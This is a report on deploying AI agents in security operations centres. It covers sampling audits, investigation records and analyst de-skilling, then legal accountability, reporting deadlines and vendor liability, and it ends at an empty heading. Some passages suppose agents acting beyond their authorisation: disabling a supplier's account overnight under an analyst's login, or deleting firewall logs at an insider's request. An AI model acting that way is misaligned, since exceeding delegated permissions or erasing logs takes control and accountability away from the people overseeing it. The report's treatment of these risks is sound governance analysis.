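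Analysts can focus their checks on alerts where a missed attack would do the most harm. Suppose the agent has closed 10,000 alerts, ten of which hide attacks, and five of those attacks are among the 1,000 alerts about administrators and important servers. If analysts check 300 of the 10,000 alerts at random, they have about a 26% chance of including at least one attack. If they pick the 300 at random from the 1,000 instead, the chance is about 83%. They could also prioritize alerts that the agent closed without finding any records, since these made up about a third of the missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH.

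But intruders often start on an ordinary employee's computer, so some of the sample should remain random. The SOC should also record how likely each alert was to be chosen. It needs this to estimate the overall error rate, because the sample will overrepresent alerts from important systems.

In the interview with PCQuest, Bugal says the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing an agent's closed cases. A SOC should step up its reviews again whenever the model, the agent's instructions or the network changes. Someone in the organisation has to sign off on how many missed attacks are an acceptable risk.

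### What an investigation record must contain

The agent in the earlier example, which investigates a login from abroad, might instead close the alert and explain that it found no new mailbox rules. A reviewer who sees only that explanation will probably agree. The full record might show that the agent searched the wrong hour, or that it could not have found any rules because its account had no permission to read mailbox settings.

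Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, drew up a checklist for SOC reports from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. For an outsider to review an investigation, the report has to document the methods, the evidence and supporting data, and the policies and standards that applied. The checklist is for reports on alerts, not for agents' logs. An agent's record needs more detail:

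- every query exactly as the agent ran it, with its time range and result, including empty results and errors;
- copies of the log entries the agent read, because the SIEM may have deleted the originals by the time of the review;
- the versions of the model, its instructions, skills and connectors, and any saved notes it read;
- the permissions its account had at the time;
- the verdict, any action the agent took, and who approved or changed it.

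An analyst can use this record to check the evidence or rerun the investigation. A model may give different answers to the same input, so getting the same verdict from one rerun proves little. Several reruns show how stable the verdict is, though a stable verdict can still be wrong.

The agent should not be able to edit its own record. Bugal recommends sending logs to storage where nobody can alter them, and testing whether systems still log important events under heavy load. If an application never recorded an event, neither the agent nor its reviewer can find it later.

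### Why an explanation is not proof

A model generates its explanation the same way as its other output, by producing likely text, so the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its verdict. For example, the explanation for closing an alert might be that the employee was travelling, when the deciding factor was the alert's "low severity" label.

An explanation can also persuade people when it is unrelated to the case. In the Microsoft trial, nearly half of the analysts who saw a wrong all-clear accepted it, even though its explanation came from a different email. One security engineer told Thurner and colleagues that models can give sound reasoning even when they are wrong, and an analyst added that the sources they cite are not always reliable. Banstola and colleagues cite a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out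 critical details or introduced errors. None of this is a direct test of whether a SOC agent's stated reasons caused its verdict.

To check the agent's explanation for a particular verdict, a team can remove the evidence it cites and run the agent again several times. If the verdict stays the same, that evidence was probably not decisive.

Explanations are still useful as a guide to what to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some settings but reduced it when checking the answer was easier than solving the task alone. An explanation that links each claim to a log entry is therefore safer than a fluent paragraph without such links. The screenshots that the university's Companion attached to its reports also made its claims easier to check.

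### If agents do the junior work, who learns to check it?

To check an agent's decisions, people need skills that analysts have traditionally learned by sorting alerts. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of security operations centers, reports that new analysts often learn these problem-solving skills on the job because their education did not teach them. They rely on playbooks more than senior analysts do, and those who never get beyond playbooks tend to stagnate and eventually leave.

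Most of today's reviewers learned their skills before agents took over the routine cases, and future reviewers may lack those skills. In a 1983 passage quoted by *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that automated systems monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have.

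Experienced people may also lose skills they once had, which *AI as Teammate* (2026) calls de-skilling. The best-known recent evidence is a study, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), of 19 experienced doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. Before they began using AI routinely, they found a growth in 28.4% of examinations done without it; afterward, they found one in 22.4%. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of performance did not fall significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also reports that automation in aviation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, which is closer to an analyst's work.

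*Toss If Perishable* suggests that senior analysts keep their core ability to work through an incident, even though their knowledge of a particular tool fades when they stop using it. This is some reason for optimism, but only about analysts who have already acquired that ability.

There is little direct evidence from SOCs. An analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study feared that a generation would be unable to work without language models, but this was a prediction. Others reported benefits for beginners, including a CISO who said that a training assistant had made it much faster to bring new staff up to speed. Some interviewees argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that models help juniors most.

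Job figures suggest that the training route may be narrowing, though they do not measure skill. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) reports that in the G7 countries, ads for security jobs with senior titles grew 65.0% in the six months to March 2026, while those with junior titles grew 5.9%. Only 6.7% of all ads had a senior title and 0.7% a junior one, so the comparison leaves out most ads. In a July 2026 survey by the professional body ISC2, 56% of security professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level posts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hiring for the AI Era*. However, Help Net Security's *AI can't fix cybersecurity's hiring problem* (2026) describes a SANS survey in which relatively few organisations reported cutting staff because of AI.

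A SOC can use its audits as training. A junior analyst investigates a sample of closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts, then compares their own conclusions with the agent's alongside a senior colleague. Planted attacks have known answers and give the junior practice on cases that might otherwise come up once a year. The security researcher Bar Lanyado also recommends exercises with deliberately misleading model output, in Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025).

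These methods are plausible but unproven for SOC work. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without help from a model, while the researchers vary the model's reasoning, sources and stated confidence. To measure loss of skill, researchers would also have to retest the same analysts without the model after they had used it for months.

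## Who is answerable in law for a security decision an agent made?

The organisation and the people who run it are answerable for an agent's security decision. European and US rules assign cybersecurity duties to companies, boards and senior officers, and giving an agent the title of CISO does not transfer those duties to it. The law is less clear about when reporting deadlines start, because an agent can finish investigating a breach hours before anyone reads its report.

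### What a board cannot hand over

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, sets security and reporting duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital services. Article 20, reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Management body members must also take training. If the organisation breaks the rules on security measures, the authorities must be able to hold the management body liable.

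NIS2 is a directive, so each member state writes these duties into its own law, and the consequences differ between countries. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes the result as personal accountability for board members. Article 32 also lets authorities seek a temporary ban on the chief executive of an "essential" entity, the more strictly supervised of two classes. The ban applies to a "natural person", the legal term for a human being.

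Banks, insurers and other financial firms mostly follow a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Under the text in Advisera's *Article 5*, the management body must "bear the ultimate responsibility" for the firm's technology risk. According to FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, this includes providing resources and setting limits on acceptable risk. A bank's board would therefore have to answer for a decision to accept an agent that misses one attack in twenty.

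Organisations may delegate the security work itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) adds detail to NIS2 for certain digital businesses, including cloud providers, online marketplaces and companies that run security for others. These businesses should consider roles such as CISO and incident handling officer, and may assign roles to outside parties such as technology suppliers. But the management body must still approve the overall security policy. This duty is separate from how a contract divides the cost of a mistake.

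A Splunk executive argues in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that the CISO usually has to explain an agent's bad decision to the board or a regulator. That may be true in practice, but NIS2 and DORA place the duty on the management body, and many CISOs are not members of it.

### Who signs in New York

New York's rule for financial companies comes closest to covering a case where an agent holds the title of chief information security officer (CISO). The rule applies to banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), and it defines a CISO as a "qualified individual". A company may use a CISO from an outside provider, but it stays responsible for compliance and must appoint a senior member of its own staff to oversee the provider.

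By 15 April each year, the company must either certify that it materially complied with the rule in the previous year or acknowledge that it did not. BakerHostetler's *Are you ready for it* explains that an acknowledgment must identify the sections the company did not comply with and either give a timeline for fixing the problems or confirm that they have been fixed. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO sign. If the company has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for its cybersecurity programme signs instead, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*.

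If an insurance broker dismisses its CISO and gives the title to an AI agent, it has no CISO under the rule's definition. The second signature then falls to the senior officer responsible for the programme, who in a very small firm may be the owner. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for insurance agencies, says a person who holds both positions signs in both places. Most of the association's members have no CISO, and 92% qualify for an exemption from part of the rule, but they still have to file.

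The company must keep the documents that support its filing for five years. An officer who signs the filing because the agent's dashboard showed no problems therefore needs to know what the dashboard measured. The CISO must also report significant events to the board or senior officers in good time. Under NYDFS's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 23 § 500.4*, the board must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, though it may use advisers. The last requirements of the 2023 amendment took effect on 1 November 2025, according to ComplianceForge, a company that sells compliance documents.

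Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023 place further duties on companies listed in the United States. Their annual reports must describe the board's oversight of cyber risk, the management positions responsible for it, and the expertise of the people in those positions. Naming an agent would not meet that last requirement. Companies must also report serious incidents publicly. Banking associations asked the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw the incident-reporting requirement, so companies should check the current text.

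### When each reporting period begins

One break-in can set off several deadlines, and they do not all start at the same moment.

| Rule | What starts the period | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Awareness of a breach of personal data | 72 hours |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification |
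| DORA | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after awareness |
| New York's financial rule | A determination that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours |
| SEC rules | A decision that the incident is material to investors | Four business days |

Under the last three rules, a decision by the company helps determine when the reporting period starts. According to DORA's reporting rules, in a text published by the Council of the EU, supervisors need to hear quickly, but some firms need time to deal with the incident first. The SEC expects a company to decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, so the company cannot postpone the deadline indefinitely by not deciding.

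The GDPR and NIS2 reporting periods depend on awareness, which is harder to apply to an agent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats an organisation as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). The Commission's implementing regulation uses the same phrase for significant incidents under NIS2, but only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, and only for the digital businesses the regulation covers. Hospitals and power companies have to look to their national law and regulators.

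### A breach found at 02:00 and read at 09:00

Suppose an online marketplace in the EU runs an agent overnight. At 02:00 on Monday the agent reports that someone used a stolen administrator password to copy the customer database. Nobody is on duty. An analyst reads the report at 09:00, checks the logs, and confirms the theft at 10:00.

Both laws apply. The theft exposes customers to fraud, so the GDPR requires a report. For marketplaces, the implementing regulation also treats an incident as significant if a suspected attacker has compromised the confidentiality of data related to the service. The company could count from any of three moments:

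| The company becomes aware when | NIS2 early warning due | GDPR report and fuller NIS2 notification due |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes its report | Tuesday 02:00 | Thursday 02:00 |
| The analyst reads it | Tuesday 09:00 | Thursday 09:00 |
| The analyst confirms it | Tuesday 10:00 | Thursday 10:00 |

The case for 10:00 is that the EDPB allows an organisation a short investigation after it detects a possible incident, and the organisation may not count as aware during that time. In a similar example from the EDPB, a company detects a possible intrusion, checks its systems, and becomes aware when it confirms that someone has compromised personal data. The Commission's recital for NIS2 also places awareness after an initial assessment.

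Where real attacks are rare, even AIDA's escalations would mostly be false alarms, so an escalation alone would not give a company reasonable certainty. A company that treated every escalation as awareness would send regulators many false reports.

But besides escalating an alert, the marketplace's agent followed the login, found the copied database and recorded the evidence. An agent as fast as Anthropic's CLUE could complete the "short period of investigation" within minutes. If a night analyst had reached the same conclusion from the same evidence at 02:00, a regulator would have good reason to treat the company as aware from then. There seems little reason to give the company seven more hours because it used an agent instead.

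The guidelines also contain support for 09:00. The EDPB mentions log analysers as a technical way to find irregularities, and recommends sending information about security events to a responsible person, who establishes whether a breach has occurred. On this reading, the agent is a tool, and awareness requires a person. However, most of the text comes from guidelines that the EDPB's predecessor revised in 2018, when log analysers raised alerts but did not complete investigations.

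The EDPB has also left open whose knowledge counts, even among humans. In a response to the *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Rasle (2022) asks whether the person who knows of the breach must be at the top of the organisation or can be any member of it. Rasle says that some employees deliberately delay telling senior management because they wrongly believe this keeps the 72 hours from starting. The EDPB adopted the final guidelines five months later without answering the question or saying how long a "short" investigation may last.

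For a bare alert, 10:00 seems the most defensible start of the reporting period. For a finished investigation with clear evidence, the company should plan on 02:00. It then loses seven of its 72 hours under the GDPR and seven of its 24 under NIS2, which is inconvenient but manageable because both laws let it send basic information first and add details later. The EDPB also says there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

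Dating awareness from the later time would not excuse the delay. The EDPB treats the ability to detect, address and report a breach promptly as part of the security that the GDPR requires. A regulator could accept that awareness began at 09:00 and still ask why nobody read a report of a stolen database for seven hours. If the company had set the agent to hold its reports until morning, the delay would look deliberate. An agent that finds strong evidence of a breach should therefore alert someone immediately, even at night.

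The answer changes if an outside security company runs the agent and handles the personal data on the marketplace's behalf. The GDPR then requires the security company to tell the marketplace about a breach without undue delay, and the company does not have to assess the risk to customers first. According to the EDPB, the marketplace should in principle be considered aware of the breach once the company has told it. The same problem can still arise, because the company's agent might send its message at 02:05 to an inbox that nobody reads until 09:00.

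### If the agent closed the alert

Suppose the agent looked at the same login at 02:00, judged it harmless and closed the alert, and three weeks later the customer database appeared for sale online.

The company can argue that it became aware of the breach only when it saw the sale. Until then, nobody in the company believed there had been a breach, and the only assessment on record was that there had not been one. This argument seems strong if the agent had run sensible searches and a skilful intruder had left little trace. The 72 hours would then begin when the company established that the data was real.

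The best argument against the company also comes from the EDPB's guidelines, which say an organisation has to act on any initial alert and establish whether a breach has occurred. If it doesn't act in time and a breach later becomes apparent, regulators could treat this as a failure to notify. Whether closing an alert counts as acting on it probably depends on what the agent did first. If the agent closed the alert without retrieving any records, as agents in ALERT-BENCH often did, the company would struggle to show that it had investigated.

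A full record of the agent's searches therefore matters in law as well as for checking its work. The record could show that the agent examined the right evidence and made an understandable mistake, or that it found the copied database and still called the login harmless. In the second case, a regulator might argue that the company had held the decisive evidence since 02:00, though the guidelines do not specify whether a company can be aware of a breach when no person has read the evidence.

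Having an analyst approve the closure would not necessarily help the company. A person would then have seen the alert, which makes it easier to argue that the company knew enough to investigate. A hurried approval would also be poor evidence that the analyst had really checked the alert.

Even if the company reports on time after discovering the sale, the authority can examine whether its security was adequate. A company that never tested how often its agent misses attacks would have little to offer in its defence. The EDPB treats late notification and inadequate security as separate infringements. The maximum fine for failing to notify is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

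### When the agent causes the incident

An agent that shuts down the wrong server can cause an incident under NIS2, even if no attacker is involved. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services.

The European Commission sets thresholds at which certain businesses must report a significant incident, and an agent could cross them quickly. If a DNS provider's agent isolates its lookup servers and the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, the provider has to report it. The same limit applies to a company that sells security monitoring. If its service depends on one model, an outage at the model's supplier can be enough to cross that limit.

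Two smaller incidents within six months count as one significant incident if they have the same apparent root cause and together cost more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For example, if an agent isolated a payment server twice in that period because of the same faulty instruction, at a cost of €300,000 each time, the two incidents would together count as significant. A SOC should therefore record the agent's own errors as possible incidents and check whether they share a cause.

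The regulation also treats the length of an outage separately from when the company became aware of it. If the company can't tell when a disruption began, it must count from when it detected the incident or when its logs recorded it, whichever came first. A closed alert could therefore increase the measured length of an outage and make a minor incident reportable, even though the reporting deadline starts later.

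### Changes under negotiation in the EU

The GDPR deadline may soon become longer. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, companies currently have to report incidents under several laws, including the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single place to report incidents as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

The EU member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that they want to give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach of personal data. Companies would have to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, whereas now they must report any breach unless it is unlikely to pose a risk. The member states prefer a reporting point in each country to a single one for the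 whole EU.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations start only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. A longer deadline would make the seven hours between 02:00 and 09:00 matter less but would not settle when a company becomes aware.

### Is a security agent high-risk under the EU AI Act?

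An agent that does only cybersecurity work is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act places its heaviest duties on certain listed uses, one of which is as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as electricity, water and essential digital networks. Under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, so an agent that only protects a power company's computers would probably not qualify.

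The word "solely" narrows the exclusion. If the power company also has the agent adjust equipment to prevent overheating, the agent has a second purpose that concerns physical safety. Because the exclusion is in a recital, it guides how courts read the Act but does not bind them as an article would.

Some agents could also be high-risk because the Act lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. An agent that searches login records for intruders does not obviously do this, while one that scores employees by how likely they are to steal data comes much closer. Anthropic's team asked CLUE whether three contractors had opened documents they should not have seen, a use that falls in between. A company that starts using its SOC agent to watch its own staff should therefore reconsider how the Act classifies it.

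The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU adopted the AI part of its simplification package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for the rest.

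Other parts of the Act already apply, though few concern a SOC directly. Developers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2025. Since August 2026, providers of systems that interact with people have had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This could affect an agent that messages an employee to ask whether a login from Spain was theirs. Under the original Act, organisations that use AI also had to give their staff enough understanding of it. The Commission proposed softening that duty in the same package, so organisations should check the amended text.

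### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

US authorities have pursued two security chiefs in well-known cases, both over what their companies told others. In 2016 hackers copied data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified to the agency days before he learned of the new one.

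Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data, and Uber did not tell the FTC about the breach. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

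Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. In *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western United States rejected this argument and upheld both convictions. The prosecutors had to prove that Sullivan knew about the breach and took steps to hide it, not that his security was poor.

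### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 the public learned that hackers had planted malicious code in its updates, which thousands of customers installed. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and Timothy Brown, its head of security, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's defences.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case. He rejected the claims about how SolarWinds had described the attack after discovering it, and the argument that weak cybersecurity breached the rules on internal accounting controls. He allowed fraud claims to proceed over a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong password and access controls. The SEC alleged that internal documents showed serious weaknesses in those controls and that Brown knew of the weaknesses.

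The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, so the case gives security chiefs less protection than the dismissal might suggest. In the July 2024 ruling, a judge had let a fraud claim proceed where a company's public description of its security allegedly contradicted its internal records.

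### What this means for someone who relied on an agent

The reasoning in both cases suggests that an honest mistake is much less dangerous to a CISO than a false statement about it, although neither case had to decide whether a CISO may rely on an agent's verdict. If an agent wrongly closes an alert and the CISO never learns of the breach, the CISO has nothing to conceal. If the CISO does learn of it, telling the agent to relabel the incident as expected behaviour, or leaving it out of a report to a regulator, would look much more like what Sullivan did.

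Agents may make it harder for companies and their managers to claim ignorance, because agents record what they find. A scanner like Cloudflare's can leave engineers a list of thousands of findings. If a company with such a list tells customers that it promptly fixes all known weaknesses, the list is written evidence that the statement is false. A manager who received a weekly summary of the list would find it hard to deny knowing about the weaknesses.

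Statements about the agent itself carry the same risk. A company might advertise that analysts review every alert around the clock when an agent closes nearly all of them and nobody reviews its decisions. The claim may have been true before the company started using the agent. Whoever signs the New York certification or approves the annual report should therefore compare what the company says about its monitoring with what the agent is set up to do.

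The two US cases are less reassuring for European board members. NIS2 and DORA require the management body to oversee security, whether or not anyone lies about it. A board that let an agent close alerts without asking how many attacks it misses could face questions about its oversight, even if the company reported the breach promptly and in full.

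## How is responsibility divided between the organisation, its staff and its suppliers?

The organisation that uses an agent makes most of the decisions that lead to a missed attack, and it usually bears most of the loss. Vendors and model developers make fewer of those decisions, and their contracts often limit what they have to pay. The analyst who approved the agent's verdict is the easiest person to blame, but may have had the least control over it.

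### Six decisions behind one missed attack

In the earlier example of the online marketplace, the agent dismissed a login with a stolen administrator password, and the intruder copied the customer database. Suppose the marketplace bought the agent from a security vendor, which had built it on another company's model, and an analyst approved the closure the next morning. An investigation might trace the miss to these decisions:

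| Decision | What happened | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent | The CISO bought it for its results on phishing, then gave it login alerts too | The marketplace |
| Setting the threshold | The agent closed any alert it was 90% sure was harmless | The vendor chose this default, and the marketplace could have changed it |
| Granting access | IT staff let the agent read login records but not the database's own log | The marketplace |
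| Accepting the miss rate | The CISO accepted a rate of 5%, based on the vendor's test | The vendor ran the test, and the marketplace relied on it |
| Changing the model | The vendor switched models two weeks earlier because the old one was being retired | The developer set the retirement date, and the vendor chose the replacement |
| Reviewing the verdict | An analyst approved this closure and 399 others that day | The analyst approved it, and the SOC manager set the workload |

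The marketplace made or could have changed every decision except the switch to a new model.

To find out which decisions mattered, the marketplace can rerun the case from the agent's full record, changing one thing at a time. Suppose the agent still closes the alert in nine runs out of ten with a stricter threshold, but escalates it in nine out of ten when it can read the database log. The lack of access to the log then explains the miss much better than the threshold does. The marketplace may not be able to test the change of model this way, because the developer has withdrawn the old one, and that would make it hard to show that the vendor or the developer contributed.

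The IT staff who withheld the database log contributed to the miss, but they may have applied least privilege correctly. If so, the fault would lie with whoever gave the agent the job without access to the evidence it needed.

Errors are harder to trace when several agents share the work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a payment that goes wrong after one agent plans it, another retrieves the data and a third carries it out. Each agent has a narrow task and the logs are scattered, so investigators may not be able to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

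An organisation can assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests how to divide them. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they can reach, and product teams build, test and monitor them. Cybersecurity teams set baseline safeguards and attack the agents to find weaknesses, while users follow the rules and report faults. This division fits a SOC agent poorly, because the security team may build, use and check it. Someone outside the SOC, such as an internal auditor, should then do some of the checking.

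### Who signs for the misses

A SOC that receives ten attack alerts a day and has a 5% miss rate will wrongly close about 180 of them a year. IMDA notes that some risk always remains after an organisation has put limits on an agent, and asks the organisation to judge whether it can tolerate that risk.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, says that only people with the authority to accept a risk can deliberately accept it. He recommends a live risk register and an executive risk council, so that a changed risk score reaches someone who can act on it. Reviewing the register quarterly is too slow for systems that change more often.

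A useful acceptance would state who signed it, the agent's job, the miss rate, the kinds of attack in the test and the model version. It would also lapse whenever the model, the instructions or the agent's access changed. The marketplace CISO's acceptance would have lapsed when the vendor switched models, two weeks before the break-in, and the company would have had to retest the agent or return its alerts to analysts.

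The person who signs also needs the power to refuse. If the board has already cut the night shift and spent the money on the agent, the CISO's signature records the board's decision.

### Whose login the agent uses

Clinton describes a spectrum of agent identities. At one end, an agent has its own service account for a single purpose, as Anthropic's incident-response agent does. At the other end, an employee directs an agent that uses the employee's own login, as with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. Clinton holds that employee accountable for the result, as for anything else done with that login.

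An agent can act under a person's identity in systems that the person is not watching. Suppose an analyst lets an agent use her login to follow up alerts overnight, and at 03:00 it disables a supplier's account. The supplier's system records that the analyst did it, although she was asleep. She authorised the agent, but perhaps only to search, and her manager may have told her to set it up that way. Clinton warns that incidents become unexplainable when accountability is ambiguous.

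If no human identity is attached to a service account, its login alone does not show who is responsible for it, so the organisation has to name an owner. When an employee uses an agent, the organisation also needs records that separate the employee's actions from the agent's. Claude Cowork can stream the agent's actions to an organisation's SIEM, but according to Clinton, its activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs as of July 2026.

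IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where needed, tying it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The organisation should record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user, and no user should be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. In the overnight example, the log would then record that the agent disabled the account on the analyst's behalf and what she had allowed it to do. IMDA acknowledges that current login systems handle some cases badly, such as an agent that serves several people with different permissions or creates further agents to help it.

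An agent can also have more access than the person instructing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. An insider without administrator rights asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider is responsible for the request, but someone else gave the agent permission to delete logs and let it accept instructions without checking who sent them. The agencies want systems to check the identity of whoever makes a request and to record each delegation with an expiry date.

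### What contracts leave with the customer

A customer that buys an agent from a vendor keeps its legal duties. Under DORA, a financial firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, and New York's financial rule applies much the same principle to firms that use an outside CISO. A regulator can therefore pursue the customer for missing an attack even if the vendor caused the failure. The customer then has to recover what it can from the vendor under the contract.

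Contracts often cap a vendor's liability. Suppose a marketplace pays its vendor €200,000 a year, the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, and a breach costs €6 million. Even if the vendor were entirely at fault, the marketplace would bear €5.8 million of the cost. The marketplace probably has no contract with the model developer. The vendor does, but that contract may also cap liability.

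IMDA advises organisations to specify in the contract who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether the agent is an acceptable risk. IMDA also recommends checking that the product offers separate credentials for each agent and logs each agent's use of tools. If it does not, the organisation can choose another product or keep sensitive data away from the agent.

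Singapore updated the framework in May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version separates the duties of companies that provide an agent platform from those of companies that build a system or app on it. It also recommends strict control of changes, because a small change to a complex system can have large effects. For the marketplace, the most useful contract term would have been a right to advance notice of a new model and time to test it before the switch.

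### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known dispute over harm done by a defensive tool concerns ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on individual computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update relied on 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one.

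Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike skipped routine testing, did not release the update in stages, and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports. Delta also says a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

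In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says Delta can pursue much of its lawsuit. However, Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge threw out the most serious claims, including fraud and product liability. The ruling is weak evidence of who will win, because a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail.

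The contract's cap on liability may matter more than the verdict. A lawyer for CrowdStrike put its liability at less than $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), which is under 2% of the loss Delta claims. Whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent matters because courts often refuse to let a contract limit a company's liability for gross negligence. According to Transportation Today, however, the ruling suggests that the contract will limit any damages. CrowdStrike has also filed a suit to limit its liability, according to the encyclopedia entry *Delta Air Lines v. CrowdStrike*.

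The case was still going on in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, and there appears to have been no judgment on who was at fault since. Others who lost money have had mixed results:

- A federal judge dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders, and earlier one by airline passengers. One passenger has asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, as Curley (2026), in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, reports.
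- Delta's own customers may pursue some of their claims against the airline, according to Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*.
- United Airlines and its cyber insurer are suing each other over United's losses. The insurer argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, as Patti (2026), in *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, reports.

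A company whose agent shut down its systems after an untested change of model could make an argument similar to Delta's. A missed attack would be harder to blame on the vendor, because an intruder did the damage and the customer's own settings may have contributed. The vendor could also point out that the customer had accepted a 5% miss rate. It might also argue that the customer made the damage worse, as CrowdStrike and Microsoft do when they say Delta refused their help.

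### How far product liability reaches

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, from 2024, lets individuals claim compensation from manufacturers, who can't use contracts like these to exclude their liability. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers remain liable for defects in updates they control. If the defect is in the model, its developer may be liable alongside the vendor.

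Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the marketplace could not use it to recover lost revenue. It covers death, injury and damage to property or data, with exceptions for things used for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own, so most customers whose details the intruder copied could not claim.

A claim is more likely to arise in a hospital. If an agent wrongly isolates a server and a patient is injured because doctors can't see the test results, the patient might be able to sue the vendor. If the hospital built the agent itself, it counts as the manufacturer, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes companies that make a product for their own use.

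The European Commission had proposed a separate law to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Those claims still depend on national law.

### The analyst as a crumple zone

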